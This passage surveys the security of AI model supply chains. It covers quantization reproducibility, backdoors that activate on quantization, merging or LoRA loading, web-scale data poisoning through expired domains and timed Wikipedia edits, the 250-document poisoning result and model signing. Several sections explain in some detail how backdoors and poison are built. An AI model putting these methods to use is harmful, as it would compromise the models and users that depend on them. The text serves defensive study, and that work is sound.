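The source weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of the 198 repositories, or 111 if the repository itself has to include the source weights. No repository fully documented the environment, which was almost inevitable because GGUF has no standard field for it. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp version, but none gave the compiler's floating-point setting.

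The environment matters because of how llama.cpp rounds weights. It divides them into small blocks and stores a whole-number code for each weight and a scale for each block. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.32 gets the code 3 and reads back as 0.3. The program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error.

That search involves many sums of the form a × b + c. Some processors can do the multiplication and addition in one step and round once, which is called floating-point contraction. Without contraction, the computer rounds after each operation. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. With contraction the answer is 0.0088, but without it the product first rounds to 5.61 and the answer is 0.01. When two scales are nearly tied, a difference like this can change which one the search selects, and therefore the stored scale and codes.

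By default, the compiler used contraction on an Apple computer but not on a Linux PC. For one small Qwen model, this changed 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, mostly by tiny amounts. Turning contraction off made the files from the two machines identical, with no measurable loss of quality.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories published by the account bartowski, which shares its source weights and calibration files. The table shows how many of the eight files had exactly matching weights:

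| Information used | Linux PC | Apple computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and published files | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 | 2 |
| The same, plus the recipe, with contraction off | 7 | 5 |

The quantization recipe isn't secret, since the header of the finished file lists the precision of each array, but the label on the model card isn't enough to reproduce it. The PC's default build already had floating-point contraction off, so turning it off explicitly made no difference. The two extra failures on the Apple computer came from blocks of zeros that it stored with different codes for the same value.

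The eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release that compiles differently depending on the build machine's processor. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the best of them matched 170 of the file's 339 arrays.

They also tried to recreate one calibration file from the sample text that bartowski had linked. None of the 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but using the recreated file changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. The publisher therefore has to share the calibration file itself.

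The score of 0 out of 198 reflects only what publishers record. Someone willing to guess the environment can rebuild at least three of the files. Making this routine for new files would take little effort. llama.cpp could turn contraction off by default, and publishers could record the version, the build settings and the recipe. A proposal to fix the contraction problem was still open in September 2026.

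### What an exact match proves

An exact match shows that the uploader didn't alter the weights while quantizing them. A near match is much weaker evidence. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could make about 2 million small changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights and pass them off as differences between machines. In one test, changes too small for their statistical check to detect made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

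Even an exact match doesn't show that the copy works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) describes five files that were exact quantizations of the released weights but solved none of 164 coding tasks, though they still produced fluent text at normal speed. One answer had an introduction and the first lines of a function, but no code for the task itself. Quantizing with calibration data restored much of the lost ability.

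Confirming that a quantized copy matches its source doesn't help if the source weights are malicious, because the copy will be malicious even if it was quantized honestly. Malicious source weights can also appear safe until someone quantizes them.

### Models that turn harmful when quantized

An attacker can publish a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it, because quantization rounds many different weights to the same stored value. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, both 0.27 and 0.33 become 0.3. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave, then trains it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. Quantizing the published model then produces the same weights as quantizing the misbehaving one, so the bad behavior returns.

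GGUF's search for scales makes the exact ranges impractical to calculate, but Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that estimates are good enough. They tested separate attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different goal:

| Measure | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
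| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

A cautious user comparing the full-precision models would have preferred the altered one for writing secure code. The attacker doesn't need to control the quantization or know which common GGUF type people will choose, since one altered model worked across nine types. But the attack may not be easy to reproduce everywhere. In a preliminary test, Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a model with half a billion weights and didn't get a working attack.

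Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can push them out of the attacker's ranges. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, this restored the security of the code, but the right amount depended on the model, and an amount that suited a small Qwen model began to damage Llama. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports a different defense that cut the success of such attacks from about 97% to between 0.1% and 18%, but only on small image classifiers.

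Quantization doesn't reliably remove ordinary backdoors either. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents edited backdoors directly into the weights of models that check images for harmful content. One backdoor still worked every time at 4-bit and 8-bit precision. Quantizing the other edited models removed their backdoors but also ruined the models.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that such attacks depend on people testing at full precision and quantizing afterward. The simplest precaution is to test the quantized file that will be used, though a test can still miss a behavior nobody thought to look for.

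### Merges

A merge combines the weights of several models without further training. If two fine-tuned versions of a base model have changed a weight from 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.4, averaging those two values gives 0.6. People merge models to combine, for example, one that is good at coding with one that is good at languages. The models normally have to come from the same base. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has more than 160 merged descendants on Hugging Face.

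Averaging weakens whatever each model learned. The first model's change of +0.3 adds only +0.15 to the result, so a backdoor that depends on such changes can fade. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing backdoors in image classifiers worked less than 20% of the time after merging. It then introduced a backdoor designed to work whether the compromised model's share of the merge was large or small, which succeeded more than 90% of the time.

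Backdoors in language models can also survive merging if they are designed to. In *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), merging reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in Llama 3 8B from 100% to zero, but a backdoor designed to survive merging kept a success rate of 92% to 100% across four merging methods.

A newer type of backdoor stays inactive until the model is merged with others. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, trained a model that refused harmful requests with or without the trigger. Its weights were close to a boundary beyond which the trigger would work, and merging pushed them across it. During training, they simulated merges that made the backdoor hard to activate, so the attacker didn't need to know which other models the victim would use.

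On its own, the altered model gave no harmful answers to the test requests. Once merged with one or two clean models, it answered 86% to 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The merged Llama models also answered up to 17.5% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for a clean merge, a difference that a careful tester might notice. A detector that looks for triggered prompts did little better than guessing on the altered models but worked well on the merged ones. Developers therefore need to test the merged model as well as its component models.

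An attacker can also split a harmful change between two models that the victim then merges. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this attack called TrojanMerge. The merged models gave harmful answers to 72% to 85% of harmful requests without a trigger. But the victim has to choose both of the attacker's models, and those models were less safe on their own than the paper suggests. For one Llama 2 model, the rate of harmful answers rose from 3% to 26% before merging.

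### Adapters

An adapter is a small file of changes that a program adds to a model's weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores the changes to each large matrix as two much smaller matrices, which are multiplied together to get the full set of changes.

For example, take a column containing 0.1 and 0.2, and a row containing 1 and 3. Multiplying each number in the column by each number in the row gives the changes to a 2-by-2 matrix:

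| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Row 2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

This saves no space for such a small matrix, but for one with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter (16 such columns and 16 such rows) stores about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put backdoors in adapters. An attacker can also imitate an existing adapter. The method in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) needs only the adapter's published files and public information about its task, not the original training data.

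In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a malicious adapter to react to the rounding errors that appear when someone quantizes the base model. Both the base model and the quantization were benign and outside the attacker's control.

One of the adapters screened requests for unsafe content. At full precision, it wrongly passed about 7% of requests in the category the attacker had chosen, the same as the benign adapter it imitated. After the base model was quantized to 4 bits, it passed 48% to 94%, depending on the quantization method. Two other adapters, one for financial text and one for choosing software functions, made the attacker's chosen mistake in 44% and 55% of targeted cases when the base model was quantized in GGUF format, even though the attack hadn't been trained on GGUF.

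To catch this, Li, Zhu and colleagues recommend running the same questions through the adapter on the original base model and on the quantized one, and rejecting the adapter if quantization introduces too many new mistakes in any category. The questions have to include the kind of input the attacker targeted, because the adapter behaves well on the rest.

Other defenses inspect the adapter without running it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics for each adapter and trained a simple classifier on them. It correctly classified every test adapter for three small language models. But it learned from examples of poisoned adapters, so it may not recognize a new kind of attack. Li, Zhu and colleagues report that their malicious adapter's weight statistics stayed close to those of a clean one.

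### How flagged models spread

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged as unsafe by January 2026:

| Where the models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 code repositories |
| Parents of fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 fine-tuned models |
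| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One flagged sentiment classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned descendants had switched to Safetensors.

These figures show how far a bad model could spread, but they don't measure how many people ran malicious code. Flags can also be false alarms. The flagged model with the most descendants was a YOLO model, and scanners often flag that family wrongly. The most referenced model on GitHub was one that Hugging Face uses for testing.

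Nguyen and colleagues also found 553 cases of code that loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported problem. Some rely on PyTorch's default settings, so a recent version of PyTorch may block the attack. None of the 289 models in that part of the study had been flagged for a backdoor.

Whether a derived model inherits a threat depends partly on the kind of threat. Loading a malicious pickle file to fine-tune a model may run the hidden code, but the fine-tuned model is saved to a new file, which usually won't contain that code. A backdoor in the weights, however, can survive fine-tuning and reach everyone who uses the new model.

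### Tracing a model's ancestors

Hugging Face records a model's ancestry in a field called `base_model`, which the uploader fills in. Nguyen and colleagues used this field to build their family trees. Of the flagged models, 22% named a parent. The other 78% include models trained from scratch, so 78% is only an upper limit on how many omitted a parent. The researchers took the entries as given and didn't measure how many are wrong. Even an honest uploader can end up with a wrong entry, as happened with the mislabeled Olmo mirror.

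The weights can reveal a parent that the uploader didn't name. If someone has added a LoRA adapter to a model, subtracting the parent's weights leaves only the adapter's changes, which have a recognizable pattern. In the small example above, the second row of changes is exactly twice the first. Subtracting an unrelated model's weights wouldn't leave this pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it either, but it usually leaves most weights close to the parent's.

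Subtracting one model's weights from another's can reveal that they are related only if the investigator already has a likely parent to compare. The result also doesn't show which model came first, because subtracting in the opposite order gives the same pattern with the signs reversed. A dishonest uploader can hide the relationship by reordering a model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers. The investigator would have to undo the reordering before comparing the models.

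Nearly every weight in a quantized copy should be within a rounding error of the parent's. Comparing the weights can therefore give good evidence of where the copy came from, but a copy with the small edits in Liu and Tsai's tests would also pass.

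## LAION and the poisoning of web-scale training data

A derived model can inherit a backdoor from its parent, and the parent can learn one from its training data. Much of that data comes from the public web, where an attacker can plant text or images without access to the model maker's systems. Such poisoning is meant to change what a model learns, whereas the malicious dataset at Hugging Face in July 2026 was used to break into the machine that opened it.

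### A dataset made of web addresses

LAION-400M, published in 2021 by the organization LAION, is a dataset for training models that connect images with text. Each of its 408 million entries contains the web address of an image and the caption that accompanied it, but not the image itself. To train on the dataset, people run a program that downloads the images from the original websites.

LAION distributes a list of image addresses instead of the images, which would be expensive to store and would raise copyright and privacy problems. The images in its later dataset, LAION-5B, take up several hundred terabytes. *LAION-5B* (2022) presents the list as a way to let people withdraw, since a photo that someone gets a website to delete also drops out of the dataset.

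Whoever controls a website that LAION links to can replace the photo there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues compared LAION-400M as first collected with what its links returned about five months after its release. About 175 million images no longer matched the originals exactly. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links its researchers tried no longer worked.

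### Buying expired domains

If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it and serve new images at the old addresses. The captions stay as LAION recorded them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curators and the trainer see different images.

They checked which of LAION-400M's domains had expired and what they would cost:

| Images an attacker could control | Share of the dataset | Number of images | Cost per image |
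|---|---|---|---|
| All those on expired domains | 0.71% | 2.9 million | Not all for sale |
| Those available for $1,000 | At least 0.05% | 204,000 | 0.5 cents |
| Those available for $60 a year | 0.01% | 40,800 | 0.15 cents |

The first images are the cheapest because the attacker starts with the domains that hold the most images for the money.

To test whether this is enough to affect a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or one in 408,000, in their own copy of the dataset. The replaced images all had addresses on domains the researchers could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained an image model on the altered copy. The attack made the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter label a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

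The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To see how many people still download them, the researchers bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning a "not found" error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

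The researchers also looked for real attacks by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one such domain, and its new owner was only using it to show advertisements.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so a false edit is unlikely to be live when someone collects training data at a random time. But Wikipedia doesn't allow crawling of the live site and instead publishes complete snapshots. For the English edition, it starts a new one on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a false edit is live when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

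The program that makes Wikipedia's snapshots copies articles in a fixed order and at nearly the same speed each time, so an attacker can predict when it will copy a given article. If it reached an article 5 hours and 10 minutes into the last snapshot, the attacker can edit that article a little before the same point in the next one. Wikipedia publicly announces when each snapshot begins. Carlini and colleagues usually predicted when an article would be copied to within about half an hour.

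An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied into the snapshot, so that nobody has time to correct the edit first. With the best timing, the researchers estimate that false edits would get into the snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and the estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on how fast one person can edit. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison, one at a rate of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

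### The 250-document result

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

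The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

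Models of all four sizes learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it reliably from 100. Model size made almost no difference, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a serious danger, because they could measure it without further training. They also tested a harmful behavior, complying with dangerous requests when a trigger was present, but they planted it during fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, developers have more control over fine-tuning data than over the web.

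The study tested models with up to 13 billion weights, and it didn't give the models trained from scratch on poisoned data the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that the attacker's main problem is getting a chosen page into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

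### Getting poison into the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comments would reach a training set. They inserted comments into saved web pages and posted nothing on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used for Olmo 3's data. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

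That figure includes pages with no comments, which an attacker could skip. About 6,300 comments on the remaining pages would be enough if the sites accepted them and the crawler came back. But the inserted text averaged 37.5 words, far less than one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of false claims.

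By 2026, people were deliberately serving bad data to AI crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the output of tools built by opponents of AI in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). One tool, Poison Fountain, generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Others trap crawlers in endless pages of nonsense. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training sets draw on, stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites between January and June 2026. An earlier page from one of the traps had reached FineWeb, a published training dataset.

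The usual filters check a document's form but not its correctness. A standard code filter passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code samples and 95.0% of real code from GitHub, although two-thirds of the Poison Fountain samples the researchers inspected were defective. For one kind of nonsense page, ending each paragraph with a period raised the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

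Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this material. A few hundred documents of scattered errors probably do little harm, because they don't repeatedly expose the model to one trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the general loss of quality grows with the corrupted share of the data, and that share is tiny here.

### Harmful behavior and later training

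In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up two of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three small models, then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Most of the poison that worked was ordinary-looking prose, such as technical notes, that stated the backdoor rule as a fact.

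The table shows how often an agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Weights | Trigger: a company's name in a file path | Trigger: a rare string in text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A harmful backdoor planted in web data can therefore survive later training, and larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. But the poison, at 0.1% of the data, was 100 million tokens. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare string triggered the backdoor on only 1.4% of prompts in their single run. Souly and colleagues had reliably made models produce gibberish with slightly less text. These results don't justify applying the 250-document figure to harmful agents, although Hu and colleagues didn't try the stronger file-path trigger with so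 little poison.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They trained models to favor one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised this preference by 19 percentage points in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights. After fine-tuning on clean data, 2.6 points of the increase remained, compared with 7.4 in the smallest model. Ordinary fine-tuning probably weakens a general preference more easily than a backdoor with a trigger. Neither team tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

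### Hashes and stored copies

A curator can protect a list of image addresses by publishing a hash of each image. The trainer's program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops a domain's new owner from substituting a different image, but it also discards images that a website has merely resized or recompressed.

Carlini and colleagues measured how many images a hash check would discard from Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would discard 62% of the images still online and leave a third of the original dataset. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of them. But it gives little protection, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

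The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing full hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most widely used download program, an option to check the hashes. This option matters because nearly all the download programs had ignored the hashes that two older face datasets already had. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

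According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody had saved LAION-400M's original image files, so its hashes can only be computed from a later download, including any images an attacker had already replaced.

Storing copies of the images avoids both the lost images and the dead links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that archives its images, which is legally simpler because they are in the public domain. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recommends openly licensed images for the same reason. It also notes that LAION's datasets were no longer public because they contained child sexual abuse material. Anyone who stores copies takes on responsibility for what is in them. Lists of addresses were still in use in July 2026, when *Theia* (2026) described rebuilding part of Incidents1M from its links, with a program that fetched another image whenever a link was dead.

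A maintainer can also sign each version of a dataset, but the signature has to cover the images or their hashes. LAION once published hashes of only the addresses and captions for part of LAION-5B. A signature on those hashes would still be valid if someone bought a domain and changed every image on it. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a public log of dataset versions, which would expose a maintainer who gave one user a different list from everyone else.

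### Delayed snapshots

Hashes don't protect a Wikipedia snapshot from a false edit, because the edit is already in the official copy. Carlini and colleagues propose holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would reduce the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth. Copying the articles in random order would make it harder for an attacker to predict when a given article will be copied. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it adopted either change.

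Neither remedy works for the web as a whole, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to wait for. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or filtering them separately from the rest of the page. That would block poisoning through comments, the route they studied, but not through pages the attacker owns.

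## OpenSSF Model Signing and proof of how a model was made

Model signing lets users detect altered files even if an intruder on the hub has also replaced the listed hashes, because the intruder doesn't have the publisher's secret key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed a tool for signing models with Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced version 1.0 on April 4 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. In June, OpenSSF turned the tool's signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which other software can adopt.

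### Signing and checking a model

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that OMS covers all of a model's files with one signature. If each file had its own, an attacker could combine new weights with old settings and every signature would still be valid. The process has four steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of each file.
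2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model files don't change.
4. After downloading everything, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the model files again and compares the results with the list.

As a tiny example, imagine a model with three files that each contain a single character. After the publisher signs it, someone changes the weight file from 1 to 0. The table shows the first eight characters of each hash, using the common hash function SHA-256:

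| File | Content when signed | Hash in manifest | Content downloaded | Hash of download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 6b86b273 | 0 | 5feceb66 |
| Settings | 2 | d4735e3a | 2 | d4735e3a |
| Chat template | 3 | 4e074085 | 3 | 4e074085 |

The weight file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the check fails. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature wouldn't match the manifest. The attacker could sign the new manifest with another key, which would produce a valid signature from the wrong signer, so the user's program has to check that the signer is the expected one. The attacker could also delete the signature, so a program that accepts unsigned models gives no protection.

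For large models, the signing program can hash several files at once or split a huge file into parts. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, points out that separate hashes also let users check only the files they need. For example, someone who wants the Safetensors copy of a model can check the signature without downloading the pickle copy.

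### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

A publisher can create one secret signing key and guard it for years. This is simple for users, who need only one public key to check all of the publisher's models. But a thief who copies the secret key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name until the publisher notices and tells everyone to stop trusting the key.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which nobody has to keep a secret key. Sigstore is an open-source signing system. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. An automated training job can have its own account. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, and the signer can discard the secret key.

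To check the model, a user specifies the account they expect to have signed it and the service that handles that account's logins. The certificate will usually have expired by then, but the log entry shows that the signer used it while it was valid.

A thief now has to take over the signer's account instead of copying a key. An insider with access to the signing account can still sign a model, but the signature will appear in the log, where the company can notice it if someone is watching. Sigstore's announcement therefore goes too far when it says the log means a rogue insider "cannot release new models" that appear to come from the company.

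Checking a Sigstore signature this way requires access to Sigstore's public services. Companies that keep their machines off the internet can use ordinary keys or certificates with OMS instead.

### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own software catalog, since March 2025. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* claims that this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. Signed models have a "Signed" badge on their pages. To check a signed model, a user downloads the model and its signature, fetches Nvidia's public certificate and runs the OpenSSF tool, which prints "Verification succeeded" if everything matches.

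Users who follow Nvidia's instructions download the certificate from NGC's own web address. An intruder who controlled that site could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so it is safer to get the certificate in advance or from somewhere else. The signature shows only that Nvidia published the files. For example, the catalog includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and checking it against Nvidia's certificate doesn't prove that it is the same as Meta's.

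It is unclear how many other publishers sign their models. Sigstore designed the tool so that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could check a model's signature at upload, or sign unsigned models. But the listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still classed the tool as alpha software, an early stage of development.

Few companies seem to check model signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reported in July that checking a model's signature when a server downloads it was still a manual job. Many companies run models with KServe, a program for Kubernetes. Kubernetes can check a container's signature before starting it, but KServe usually downloads the model after that check, so the check doesn't cover the model.

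Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, proposed checking signatures in the component that downloads models. In strict mode, KServe would refuse to start a model if its signature was wrong or missing, or if the check crashed. An attacker who controlled the storage could then cause an outage by deleting a signature, but Kliukovkin considers that better than running an altered model. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July. Red Hat already ships a tool that checks OMS signatures on Kubernetes, but it runs only after the download and only where an administrator has turned it on.

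### The cost of hashing large models

Hashing a large model takes time because the program has to read every byte. Kliukovkin measured how much time this adds to a download:

| | 14 GB model | 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 3.2 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Hashing during the download | 3.2 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Hashing after the download | 3.4 minutes | 57 minutes |

A single processor core can hash data faster than it arrives, so hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing the larger model afterward added 53%, because it didn't fit in the machine's memory and the program had to read it from disk again. The test machine's disk was fairly slow, so a faster one would reduce the delay.

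A check at download time doesn't catch later changes. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) cite the case of an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's models. They recommend checking a model every time a program loads it, so hashing speed matters more. In their tests, an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights.

Sentry does the hashing on the graphics chip that will run the model. An ordinary hash function works through a file from start to finish, so the chip's thousands of small processors can't share the work. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each one separately. It then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating this with the results until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the processors work at the same time. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so it needs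 about 20 rounds of pairing.

Sentry's largest speedup was 269-fold, with the hash function SHA-3. The speedup on the same chip was at most 30-fold with SHA-256, because many ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256. Sentry also hashed datasets up to 180 times faster.

GPT2-XL was the largest model in the tests, and many current models are more than 40 times its size. Sentry also hashes only the loaded weights and data, so a company would need another check for settings and templates.

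### What a valid signature doesn't cover

Anyone can sign a malicious model. The agent behind the fake Llama model could have signed it through Sigstore with a new account, and the signature would have been valid. Users would have noticed a problem only if they had required a signature from Meta, which never published a model named llama-3.2-1b-tuned.

Signatures also don't entirely remove the need to trust the hub. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, and a hub can't change the files without breaking the signature. But Kliukovkin notes that someone who controls the storage can supply an older signed version, perhaps one with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher. The user's software therefore has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer.

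A signature on the original weights doesn't cover quantized copies, because their bytes are different. Liu and Tsai point out that the person who made a copy can sign it, but that this signature shows only who made the copy, not whether they quantized the original faithfully.

A signature also doesn't protect files it doesn't cover. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the weights of 15 models unchanged and altered the wrapper, a script that builds the prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and an accompanying settings file contained two hashes. If the marker matched one hash and the wrapper's text matched the other, the wrapper added a banner to the model's answer. Someone who inspected either file alone would have had trouble seeing what the two did together.

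When the signature covered the weights or software packages but not these two files, the altered output still got through in 73% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 90% to 100% without any defense. A signature on the weights shouldn't affect a wrapper, so the drop may come from how the researchers processed and scored the answers. Signing the wrapper and settings along with the weights blocks the attack if the user requires the original publisher's signature.

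The attack is somewhat contrived because it needs a secret key on the machine where the wrapper runs, and an attacker who can put one there probably has easier options. But a simpler attack can exploit the same gap. If the publisher of a Safetensors model signed only the weights, someone could replace the separate chat template with one like Mir2k's, which made the model print a malicious command, and the signature would still be valid. OMS can cover the template too, but the publisher has to include it.

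### A signed record of a training run

A publisher can also sign a malicious file without knowing it. In 2020, intruders altered the system that the American company SolarWinds used to build its software, and the company signed the resulting malicious update. The signature was genuine, but it contained no information about how the company had built the update.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how a model was made, commonly written in the in-toto format. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists files and their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the signer's claims about them. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) already stores its manifest as an in-toto statement. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using other statements to record how a model was made, or a property such as its benchmark score.

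Suppose Ai2 wrote such a statement for the larger Olmo 3 model. The subject would be the hashes of the finished weight files, and the predicate could include:

| Part of the run | What the statement would name | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hashes of the training files, about 6 trillion tokens in all | The data team for where the text came from, the training platform for which files the run read |
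| Code | The commit hash of the training program and the versions of its libraries | The training platform |
| Settings | The number of steps, the order of the data and the starting random numbers | The training platform |
| Machines | 1,024 H100 chips and their system software | The data center's operator, or the chips themselves |

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in stages, so it would need a statement for each stage. The base model's hash would appear as an output in one statement and as an input in the next. Someone could then follow the hashes from the finished chat model back to the original text, unless a stage in between had no statement.

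How much the statement is worth depends on who wrote it. A researcher who secretly added data to a run could leave it out of a handwritten record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades this kind of evidence. Thariq and Ekanayake (2025), in *ARGO-SLSA*, describe its build levels, which run from 0 to 3. They were designed for software, but they translate fairly naturally to training:

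| Level | Evidence | What it would mean for a training run |
|---|---|---|
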